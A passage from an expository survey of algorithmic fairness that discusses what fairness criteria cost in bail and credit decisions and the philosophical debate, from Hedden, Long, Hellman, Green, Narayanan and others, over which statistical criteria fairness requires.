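The reason is that a finite list of criteria can miss differences between groups. Suppose an auditor has *m* criteria, all possible records are sorted into *m* + 2 kinds, and two groups start out identical. Some members of one group are then moved from one kind to another, without changing the group's size or any of the *m* averages that the criteria compare. These requirements give *m* + 1 equations with *m* + 2 unknowns, which always have a solution in which some people move. With one criterion, for example, the kinds could be low, medium and high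 scores, and the criterion could be the share of high scores. Moving people from low to medium makes the groups different without affecting the test, but an auditor who also compared the shares with at least a medium score would notice.

The theorem limits audits less than its name suggests. If the records can take only *d* different values, *d* − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to prove that two groups' records have the same distribution. An auditor who cares only about certain named comparisons can check just those. Under the theorem, every difference between the groups' records also counts as a violation, even if it affects no one's treatment. If the records included people's favourite colours, a difference in how many preferred blue would count. Matsui Smola and Smola therefore leave it to the people who use a system to decide which differences matter for the decision at hand.

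## What meeting a criterion costs in accuracy, safety and liberty

A court that cannot satisfy every fairness criterion can still enforce one. Doing so usually means jailing some people it would otherwise release, or releasing some it would otherwise jail. How much harm this does depends on how the court weighs crime against liberty.

### Why a single threshold does best

Suppose a court is willing to jail up to two people to prevent one crime. It then treats each detention as half as harmful as a crime, whoever the defendant is. Detaining someone with a 60 percent risk prevents 0.6 crimes on average, which outweighs the harm of detention, but detaining someone with a 20 percent risk prevents only 0.2. In general, if a detention is as harmful as *c* crimes and a person's risk is *p*, detaining that person has an average net benefit of *p* − *c*. The court therefore does best by detaining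 everyone whose risk is above *c* and nobody else. A person's group may help the court estimate *p*, but two people with the same risk get the same decision.

A single threshold can still produce very different error rates across groups. Suppose there are two new groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people have a 60 percent risk of reoffending and 40 have a 20 percent risk. In group B, 20 have a 60 percent risk and 80 have a 20 percent risk. Detaining everyone whose risk is above 50 percent jails 24 of the 56 people in A who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43 percent. In B, it jails 8 of the 72 who would not reoffend, or 11 percent.

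The court can equalize these rates by jailing more people in B or releasing people in A. Since the people it jails or releases to do this have the same risk as others in their group, it has to choose them by lot.

| | One threshold | Both rates at 43% | Both rates at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained in group A | 60 | 60 | 16 |
| Detained in group B | 20 | 49 | 20 |
| Detained who would not reoffend | 32 | 55 | 14 |
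| Released who reoffend | 24 | 18 | 51 |
| Crimes prevented minus half the number detained | 8.0 | −0.6 | 3.6 |

Raising B's false positive rate reduces liberty. The court jails about 29 more people with a 20 percent risk, 23 of whom would not have reoffended, to prevent about 6 crimes. By its own standard, the court would do better to release everybody, which scores zero. Lowering A's rate reduces safety instead. The court releases about 44 people with a 60 percent risk, and 27 of them reoffend. This is the court's best option with equal false positive rates, and it loses more than half of the benefit. It also holds the groups to different standards, because everyone in B with a 60 percent risk goes to jail while most people in A with the same risk go free.

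### An estimate for Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) made an early estimate, for real defendants, of what is lost by meeting a fairness criterion. They first proved that, among all rules with equal false positive rates, the best one sets a separate threshold for each group. If a rule jails some lower-risk members of a group while releasing higher-risk ones, the court can swap them. Lower-risk people are less likely to reoffend, so the court can jail more than one higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it releases without changing the false positive rate. The number of harmless people in jail stays the same, so the net increase in detainees consists of people who would have reoffended. Separate thresholds are also best under demographic parity, where the court jails the same share of each group,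 choosing the riskiest members.

For the estimate, they used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's file and counted a new arrest for a violent crime within two years as reoffending. They built their own risk score without using race. When one defendant who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the score was higher for the reoffender 75 percent of the time, against 73 percent for COMPAS. Every rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They then found the safest rule that met each fairness criterion. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, using 70 percent to build the score and set the thresholds and 30 percent for testing.

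| Criterion enforced | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The safest rule, which ignores these criteria, also does harm. It detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

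Because the calculation fixed the number of detainees, all the harm from meeting a criterion appears as additional crime. A court that held crime constant would instead have to jail more people. The percentages also cover two years of arrests, but pretrial detention prevents crime only until the trial, so fewer crimes are at stake than a two-year count suggests. Policing may also distort the arrest records, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that this matters less for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested for it resembles what victims report. They treat every detention as equally harmful, but acknowledge that jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without children.

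A court can also reduce the harm from errors without setting separate thresholds. It can raise the single threshold, so that it wrongly jails fewer people of every race. It can also supervise risky defendants in the community, and a false positive would then do much less harm because it would mean regular meetings with an officer instead of jail.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also object to using error rates as evidence of unequal treatment. A false positive rate depends on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the threshold. For example, everyone in one group might have a 40 percent risk of reoffending, while a second group is split evenly between people at 60 percent and people at 20 percent. The base rate is 40 percent in both. A court that detains everyone above 50 percent would detain nobody in the first group, so the false positive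 rate there would be zero, but it would detain a third of the non-reoffenders in the second. Economists studying discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality, meaning that averages over everyone above a threshold can differ even when the threshold is the same.

This is a good reason not to infer a double standard from error rates alone. But a single threshold does not prove that a system is fair, because the spread of the scores depends on what information the system uses. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, 20 percent of defendants would reoffend among both Black and white defendants, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. A malicious designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the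 same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The false positive rates would reveal this disparity, but finding its cause would require inspecting how the score was built. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization had done this on purpose, but noted that careless design could have the same effect.

### Enforcing equal error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the usual method of enforcing equalized odds. The method adjusts the decisions made from a model's scores without changing the model. For each group, every threshold gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives rates in between. The method finds the pairs of rates that every group can reach and picks the pair with the lowest loss from errors.

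In groups A and B above, the best such pair is a false positive rate of 28 percent and a true positive rate of 54 percent. In A, the court reaches these rates by jailing about 39 of the 60 people with a 60 percent risk, chosen by lot. In B, it jails all 20 people with a 60 percent risk and about 15 of the 80 with a 20 percent risk. The net benefit falls to 1.3, compared with 3.6 when only the false positive rates had to match and 8 under the single threshold.

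The loss is large because equalized odds limits every group to the rates achievable for the group hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues therefore propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires equal rates only among people with the desirable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. It needs one threshold per group and, if scores are fine enough, no lottery. They compared the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender who profits only from people at least 82 percent likely to avoid default. A single score cut-off for all races kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent.

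Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit partly as an incentive to improve predictions. Under a single cut-off, a lender that predicts badly for a small group can turn away that group's good borrowers. Equal opportunity makes the lender bear the cost of its poor predictions, and the lender, unlike the borrowers, can invest in better ones. The incentive works only if better predictions are possible. Than proves that a model too simple to capture the patterns in one group can keep treating that group worse no matter how much data the lender collects.

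Adjusting decisions in this way does not preserve calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines what a designer can equalize across groups while keeping scores calibrated in each. Imperfect calibrated scores cannot be balanced for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so the paper requires equal average scores for only one of the two, or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error.

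If the scores for the group with the larger error cannot be improved, even this limited equality requires making the other group's scores worse. The algorithm of Pleiss and colleagues picks some members of that other group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and no other calibrated method achieves the equality with fewer errors.

Suppose half of group C has an 80 percent risk of reoffending and half has a 20 percent risk, while half of group D has an 80 percent risk and half has none. People who will not reoffend score 0.32 on average in C and 0.13 in D. To raise D's average to match C's, the system has to discard the records of 70 percent of D's members and score them all at 0.40. Most of the people whose records show no risk would then be scored as having a 40 percent risk. For groups A and B, discarding every record in B would not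 be enough, because everyone in B would then score 0.28, below the average of 0.37 for people in A who will not reoffend.

Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to ignoring evidence at random, especially in medicine and criminal justice. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to aim for a weakened version of both.

### Causal criteria and their price

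All these methods work from counts of groups, scores and outcomes, which can hide morally important differences. Hardt and colleagues constructed two hypothetical cases with identical statistics for race, scores and repayment, so no test based only on those can distinguish them. In one, the most accurate credit score combines financial activity with the language spoken at home, which acts as a stand-in for race. In the other, it uses income, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ by race.

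Causal criteria depend on what would have happened under different circumstances. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, even if membership in that group would have changed their schooling or test scores. Path-specific versions prevent only some of these effects from influencing the decision. Counterfactual equalized odds compares people who would have the same outcome under a given decision. In college admissions, it requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

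In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved that these criteria almost always lead to policies that are worse on every goal they considered. They imagined admissions officers who all want more graduates and who give diversity some weight or none. For almost any population of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of these criteria, there is another policy that every officer would prefer and that admits no more students than the college has room for.

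The proof for counterfactual equalized odds starts from the fact that, with these goals, every efficient policy has one threshold per group. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one group's threshold to the other's. The number of places then fixes both thresholds, so the rates among people who would not graduate can match only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) states the result more generally for common fairness criteria.

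Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. In a simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues with 100,000 applicants, the college sees only race and a test score, and race affects the score by amounts that vary from person to person. The applicant with the best chance of admission might have had any test score if she had been of the other race. The criterion requires her average chance over all those possibilities to equal her actual chance. Because her actual chance is the highest, the average can equal it only if every chance in the average does, so everyone of the other race must have the same chance as she has. Applying the criterion to the remaining members of her own race gives them that chance too, so the college has to admit by lottery. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit by age but still not by test score.

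Counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that rejected applicants would have graduated at the same rate in each group, is a partial exception because some efficient policies satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues show that no efficient policy can satisfy it in a standard model where the college wants more students from the group with the lower average graduation rate.

"Almost always" means that exceptions are rare. The theorem gives no minimum size for the loss, which could be trivial in a particular case. The officers also care only about results. Someone who believes that a college owes applicants equal treatment, even if fewer students graduate, would not consider a constrained policy worse on every goal.

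Defenders of causal criteria can accept that meeting them reduces accuracy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures how much a predictor's errors grow when a designer blocks each causal path from a protected characteristic to the prediction. An employer could then see which paths it can't block without losing much accuracy. This matters in American employment law, which may allow proxies for a protected characteristic when a business cannot do well enough without them.

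A different defence is that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions but not the decisions based on them. Silva (2024), who helped to write the original definition, makes this point in reply to other critics in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva argues that a college could predict applicants' first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way and then allocate places with other aims in mind, such as a minimum intake from poor families. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion directly to admissions decisions, so their theorem does not rule this out. However, the final decisions may not satisfy the criterion. Silva also concedes that the original paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

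The need for a lottery rests on the assumption that disadvantage lowers some applicants' scores more than others'. If it lowered every score in one group by 50 points, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by setting that group's threshold 50 points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but think real effects vary too much for it to apply. Silva notes that no experiment can distinguish some models with a constant effect from others with a varying one, because nobody can observe the same applicant with both backgrounds. The same data may therefore be consistent with either a 50-point adjustment or a lottery.

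Silva also worries that a loan granted because of a fair prediction may leave the borrower in debt, since the prediction does not remove the prejudice that makes the business more likely to fail. Silva suggests sharing that risk through public or charitable funds, or through tax incentives for banks.

### The best attainable combinations

A decision-maker can enforce a criterion partially, for example by accepting a small gap between groups in exchange for fewer errors. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied the Pareto frontier, the set of rules for which no alternative improves either fairness or performance without worsening the other. They proved that every rule on this frontier sets a threshold for each group, whatever method produced the rule. The thresholds can be equal, as they are when only performance matters. The theorem covers many ways of measuring fairness,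 including the welfare of the worst-off group, but only one measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, which needs two.

Some of these thresholds select people below the cut-off instead of above it. One of the simulations could describe a hospital that counts treating an ill patient as a gain of 1 and treating a healthy one as a loss of 0.5. Patients gain 1 from treatment if they are ill and lose 1 from side effects if they are healthy. Fairness here means that both groups benefit equally on average. Without that requirement, the hospital would treat everyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being ill, but one group would then benefit more than the other.

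If the hospital wants the gap to be smaller than 0.18, the best rule treats the patients in the better-off group who are least likely to be ill and refuses those who are most likely to be ill. Refusing a patient who is certainly ill lowers the group's total benefit by 1, and the hospital loses 1. Achieving the same reduction by refusing patients with a 75 percent chance of illness makes the hospital lose 1.25. The hospital therefore loses least by turning away the people who need treatment most. Wilms and Heitz prove that this cannot happen under demographic parity, where every selected person counts as benefiting equally.

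A system can in effect apply separate thresholds to different groups even without data on group membership. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing method that searches for good combinations of accuracy and demographic parity in American census data. The method had no access to the protected characteristic when making decisions, but as it reduced the gap in selection rates, it used other information about each person to lower the effective threshold for one group and raise it for the other. A regulator that forbids separate thresholds would therefore have to examine how a system treats people from different groups who have the same estimated chance of the outcome, as well as which data it receives.

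## Philosophical arguments about which criteria fairness requires

The theorems prove that certain statistics cannot all be equal across groups, but this is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires more than one of those equalities. If it requires just one, a court can satisfy that one, and the remaining gaps in the other statistics are not unfair in themselves. Philosophers disagree about which criteria, if any, fairness requires, and some think the question itself is mistaken.

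### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven common criteria and argues that fairness requires at most one of them. The paper concerns when a predictor is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Hedden constructs an indisputably fair predictor and checks which criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

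Suppose everyone in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

Hedden's next premise is that this predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms. It uses only the label, which is the relevant fact and not a proxy for the room. It still makes mistakes, because a coin labelled 0.6 often lands tails, but no other method can be expected to do as well.

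The last premise is arithmetic. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are these:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
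| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

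Each row after the base rate corresponds to one criterion, and the predictor violates all ten. Only the eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, has to hold, because the scores are the true chances. The gaps arise even though the base rates are equal, because room A contains clearer cases than room B. This is the problem of infra-marginality again.

Hedden argues that the coin-toss predictions would be fair even if something depended on them. The organizers could pay people according to their scores and tosses. Some people would then be unlucky, but nobody would do worse because of the room they were in. This is meant to answer the possible objection that predicting coin tosses cannot be unfair because nothing depends on it.

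The coin case rules out ten of the eleven criteria as requirements of fairness, but it doesn't show that fairness requires the remaining one, calibration. Hedden argues separately that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, since fairness may also require making predictions without using protected characteristics or their proxies.

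Calibration within groups and blindness to group membership can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance. A predictor can then be calibrated within each room only if it takes the room into account. Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement of blindness. Anyone who thinks fairness requires both still faces a dilemma, though a different one from ProPublica's.

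Others deny that fairness always requires calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, define unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group. In one of their examples, a recommendation system discriminates because its uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off on average. In another, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores but does not discriminate, because the error rates are equal and so no group is worse off. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* argues that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

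If either argument succeeds, calibration fails the test that Hedden set for the other criteria, because a single case that is fair but violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it. Hedden could reply that hiring and sentencing are decisions, whereas the coin case concerns predictions. A decision can be acceptable even if it rests on a biased prediction.

### Groups with a history

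Room membership, unlike race, is assigned by lot. Hedden concedes that it also differs from race because it has never been a basis for oppression and does not affect which coin a person gets. But even an artificial counterexample refutes a requirement that is supposed to hold everywhere. Hedden also offers a version with real people, whose records may reflect injustice. If a calibrated algorithm scores them and they are then split at random between two rooms, the same ten criteria can fail even though nobody suffers because of their room.

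Lazar and Stone avoid the counterexample by making the requirement depend on circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a model's weaker performance for one group can matter because of the injustice behind it, even if the same gap would not matter in every possible world. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) presents Lazar and Stone's principle as holding that a model is unjust if its designers could improve its performance for a disadvantaged group without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups. The principle therefore does not require equal performance. The coin predictor would satisfy it even if everyone in room B were disadvantaged, because nobody can predict their tosses any better. A lender's model could fail if the lender had made no effort to collect useful records about poor applicants.

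Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with caution*, object to how people are counted as similar under formal criteria. For instance, two defendants with three arrests each may count as alike even if heavier policing explains one of the records. They argue that a just procedure must take account of how structural injustice has affected the people subject to it. They and others use "structural injustice" to mean social arrangements, such as segregated housing, that systematically hold some groups back.

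Hedden could accept much of this and still deny that the predictor is unfair. The unfairness may lie in society or in how officials use the predictions, and it may be better to fix it there. If a city charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, the charge burdens the poor most. The city could exempt them, but it would reduce traffic more effectively by charging everyone and cutting taxes for low earners. Hedden admits that such remedies are often unavailable. A company that sells risk scores cannot pay reparations or reform the tax code, so it may have good reason to change or withdraw even a fair predictor.

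Loi and colleagues give a more specific account of how history matters. They compare two systems that both send more police to minority neighbourhoods. One predicts where crime will occur from past crime data, while the other responds to crimes seen on cameras placed evenly across the city. Both may lead to more wrongful stops of minority residents, yet the first seems less fair. They explain this by asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. In that world, cameras would still record crimes, but past crime locations would be much less useful for predicting crime if segregation and neglect explain why it is concentrated in certain neighbourhoods.

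On this test, a bail tool can fairly use the seriousness of the current offence, or threats made during it. Prior arrests, addresses and unemployment probably fail, because they predict reoffending partly as a result of injustice. Loi and colleagues recommend caution, rather than a ban, in using such evidence to punish, but they think its unjust origin strengthens the case for using it to direct help, such as better street lighting or mediation.

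It is hard to know what a just society would be like. Loi and colleagues say that reasonable confidence is enough, which is easy to have for cameras but harder for criminal records. They suggest that prior convictions could well stop predicting crime in a society without discrimination, but some people might reoffend for reasons unrelated to injustice.

### Whether a score can mean the same for everyone

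Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the main reason for caring about calibration, that the same score should mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some may not be calibrated for others. In an example from Loi and Heitz, 100 released prisoners have a score of 0.8 and 80 of them reoffend, so the score looks right. But 81 of the 100 are men, and all 80 who reoffend are among them. A score of 0.8 therefore indicates a risk of about 99 percent for the men and zero for the 19 women.

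COMPAS had a milder form of this defect, because a high score indicated different risks for men and women. Calibration by race alone does not establish how much risk a high score indicates for a Black woman.

This is an instance of the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) explains that the probability of an event can depend on how one classifies it. Hu concludes that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. For example, the people who will reoffend are themselves a group, and a score is calibrated for them only if they all get a 1.

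A defender can reasonably ask for calibration only across groups that matter socially, such as races and sexes. But choosing those groups requires a moral argument, and the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone does not provide one. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that when a system makes predictions about many people at once, statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem, although they cannot solve it for a single individual. One such tool, multicalibration, makes a score approximately calibrated across a large collection of overlapping groups. A designer who included both sexes of every race among these groups would catch the defect in COMPAS.

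### Equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported is not unfair in itself.

Suppose a teacher gives only As and Bs to the 30 students in each of two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 80 percent of the Bs are correct. Two students in section 1 and four in section 2 therefore get a B when they deserve an A. The false positive rate, the share of students deserving an A who get a B, is 10 percent in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B in his section as in the other.

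Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. The teacher would have graded his paper the same way there, and a B would have been just as likely to be wrong. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair, and without such a complaint there is no unfairness. Long then changes the example so that the teacher is slightly harsher in section 1 and gives 12 Bs, of which only 75 percent are correct. Section 1 still has a much lower false positive rate, at 15 percent, but Filbert should now prefer section 2.

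Equalizing false positive rates can also have strange results. If a court paid people with high COMPAS scores instead of jailing them, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid.

Long suggests that equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose a caving trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, and 150 people known to be short enough apply for 120 places. Fairness requires that each of them, man or woman, has the same 20 percent chance of missing out. But a court does not know which defendants are harmless, so it cannot use a lottery to give the harmless ones equal chances.

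The argument is less convincing when group membership affects the evidence. If the teacher reads every paper the same way, the false positive rates can differ only because A papers in section 2 look more like B papers than those in section 1 do. Moving Filbert to the other section would not change his paper. But a reliable borrower who grew up poor might have had a better credit record if she had grown up rich, so she does have a reason to prefer the other group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness": poor people who would repay their loans often lack the features that would prove it. Long could answer that the borrower's complaint is about how people come to have good records, not how the bank reads them.

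Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a community already has many harmless people in jail, jailing one more may do greater damage there than elsewhere. That could justify a higher threshold for jailing its members, but the reason would be the greater damage, not the unequal rates themselves.

### Error ratios and equal care

Hellman is concerned that a court might take wrongful detention less seriously for some people than for others. On this view, fairness requires the court to weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for Black and white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman uses the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence of whether the court does so. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants (805 to 532) and about 0.8 among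 white defendants (349 to 461).

Hellman treats a gap in the ratio of false positives to false negatives only as a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The coin case shows that the ratio can differ even when base rates and thresholds are equal. Room A has three false positives and one false negative, while room B has four of each. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate how the court chose its thresholds. Because Hellman claims no more than this, Loi and Heitz consider her argument compatible with Hedden's and Long's.

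Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, not on what happens to the groups. Unequal ratios might be a sign that the decision-maker cares about the groups unequally. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people feel resentment when others fail to show them goodwill. An applicant could reasonably resent a lender who thought it mattered little if good borrowers of her race were turned away, but not one who cared equally about everyone and made an honest mistake.

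Caring equally about everyone can require different thresholds for different groups. If unnecessarily high bail does more harm to people in a disadvantaged group, a court that cares equally about everyone should be slower to impose high bail on them. Long argues for setting thresholds this way in work that the encyclopedia cites.

A drawback of the theory is that well-meaning people can run a harmful system. A designer who cares equally about everyone may still train a model on distorted arrest records, with the result that harmless people of one race are jailed more often than harmless people of other races. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the model would be objectionable if a better one were available, whatever the designer's attitude.

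### Tracking base rates and matching people

Eva finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. He therefore proposes base rate tracking, a criterion that compares average scores with base rates. The coin case satisfies this criterion, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. But because the criterion constrains only averages, a system could satisfy it while giving high scores to a group's harmless members and low scores to its dangerous ones.

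The encyclopedia questions this intuition. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Many people would think it less fair to single out the riskier passengers. Eva could reply that an airport can estimate risks accurately and still decide to treat everyone alike.

Beigang tries to remove the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds by comparing only matched people, who are alike in everything except the protected characteristic. In the earlier bail example, group A has 60 people with a 60 percent risk and 40 with a 20 percent risk, while group B has 20 and 80 such people. If the traits used for matching determine a person's risk, matching gives 20 pairs at the higher risk and 40 at the lower. Among the matched people, both groups have a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent,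 and 60 percent of flags are correct in each, so both criteria hold.

This is good evidence that the court treats people with the same risk alike. But the comparison leaves out 40 high-risk people in A and 40 low-risk people in B, who account for the gap in false positive rates between the full groups. If injustice explains why A has so many high-risk members, matching hides the effects of that injustice.

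Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether race or sex can be separated from everything else about a person. A hiring model might not be given applicants' sex but learn that people who studied mathematics do well as programmers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if being steered towards mathematics is part of what it means to be male in a given society, the model is using sex after all. A man and a woman who both studied mathematics would then differ in more than sex. Similarly, if lower income is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, matching applicants by income removes part of the difference in race. Weinberger disagrees, arguing that researchers can still study discrimination by looking at the effects of the signals that reveal a person's race or sex.

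### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics think that choosing between criteria is the wrong approach to fairness. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that anyone who calls a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green's later paper, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), argues that the criteria are too narrow because they cover only the moment of decision.

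Green's main example is a bail tool that predicts perfectly. It would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, but where Black defendants reoffend at a higher rate than white defendants, it would also jail a larger share of them. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, not only to biased policing. The tool would therefore punish Black communities for conditions that injustice created, while appearing fair.

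Green proposes changing what happens before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce the difference in risk between groups, as could decriminalizing conduct that legislators made criminal to control minorities. Courts could also do less harm to high-risk people by detaining fewer of them and offering support instead. Green reports that reoffending did not rise in several places that stopped seeking detention for people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Algorithms could help with such reforms, for example by finding people whose criminal records can be cleared. Green thinks the usual criteria are appropriate when a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy.

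Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of a whole institution, so asking whether an algorithm is fair may be like asking whether a number is heavy. Narayanan adds that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime not yet committed, to scores that defendants cannot challenge, and to the harm detention does to families and neighbourhoods.

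For a bail tool, Narayanan would start by asking whether any level of predicted risk justifies jail. Researchers can study this by asking people how much time in jail they would accept to avoid being the victim of a crime. Narayanan cites one such study by Stevenson and Mayson, which concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. Narayanan would also want defendants to receive explanations and be able to appeal, and would use fairness measures only to detect possible problems. The acceptable size of a gap between groups is a political question, and Narayanan doubts that philosophers can settle it by defending a definition of fairness.

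Defenders of the criteria can reply that abandoning algorithms does not remove the conflict, because the theorems also apply to human decision-makers, as *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out. Green's reforms could make the conflict less harmful, and equal base rates would end it, but courts have to decide whom to release in the meantime. Support programmes also have limited places. If officials use risk to choose who gets help, they still have to decide how to distribute errors, although the worse error in this case is to miss someone who needs help.

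The criteria can also reveal hidden faults, such as the malicious designer's selective use of records in the earlier example. Narayanan accepts this diagnostic use, and Hedden accepts that a fair predictor can serve an unjust institution. They still disagree, partly about whether to call a predictor fair at all and partly about where reformers should spend their effort.

### Complaints that compare no groups

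A system can treat people badly even if it treats every group equally. For example, flagging defendants by lottery satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but a defendant could reasonably object to being jailed on that basis. Long similarly distinguishes sharing the risk of error fairly from imposing no more risk than necessary, and notes that calibration does not ensure the second.

Even an accurate system makes mistakes about individuals, sometimes for arbitrary reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bank's past data include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so the model gives a low score to a new applicant named Jamila who would have repaid. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal is not a moral problem in itself, as long as the name is not a proxy for race. They argue that it becomes a moral problem if every lender uses the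 same model or data, because the applicant then cannot borrow anywhere. Comparing error rates within a single bank would not reveal this problem.

Narayanan has a further objection to automated hiring tests, such as games that record how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. He argues that making people perform for a machine to get a job would be demeaning even if the tests were equally uninformative about everyone.

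People may also be owed an explanation, partly because a defendant who knows what went into a score can point out mistakes in it. Vredenburgh argues that people also need to know in advance how institutions will judge them, so that they can act accordingly. Jorgensen makes a similar argument from autonomy and adds that criminal law must be public to be legitimate. Others think that explaining a serious decision to someone is part of treating them with respect.

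These reasons call for different explanations. A person needs to know which facts counted, and how much, to correct an error, but she needs to know what she could change to get a better result next time. If her score is based on her age or her parents' criminal records, there may be nothing she can change. Sceptics reply that human judges cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and philosophers disagree about whether algorithms should meet a higher standard.

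Finally, some argue that certain decisions require a human. Eggert points out that machines have no moral duties and cannot appreciate the moral significance of what they do. The legal scholar Citron raises the procedural concern that automation can remove the opportunity to challenge a decision where people have a right to be heard. Calo and Citron add that legislatures let agencies make certain decisions because the agencies have expertise, so an agency that hands those decisions to software may undermine the reason for its authority.

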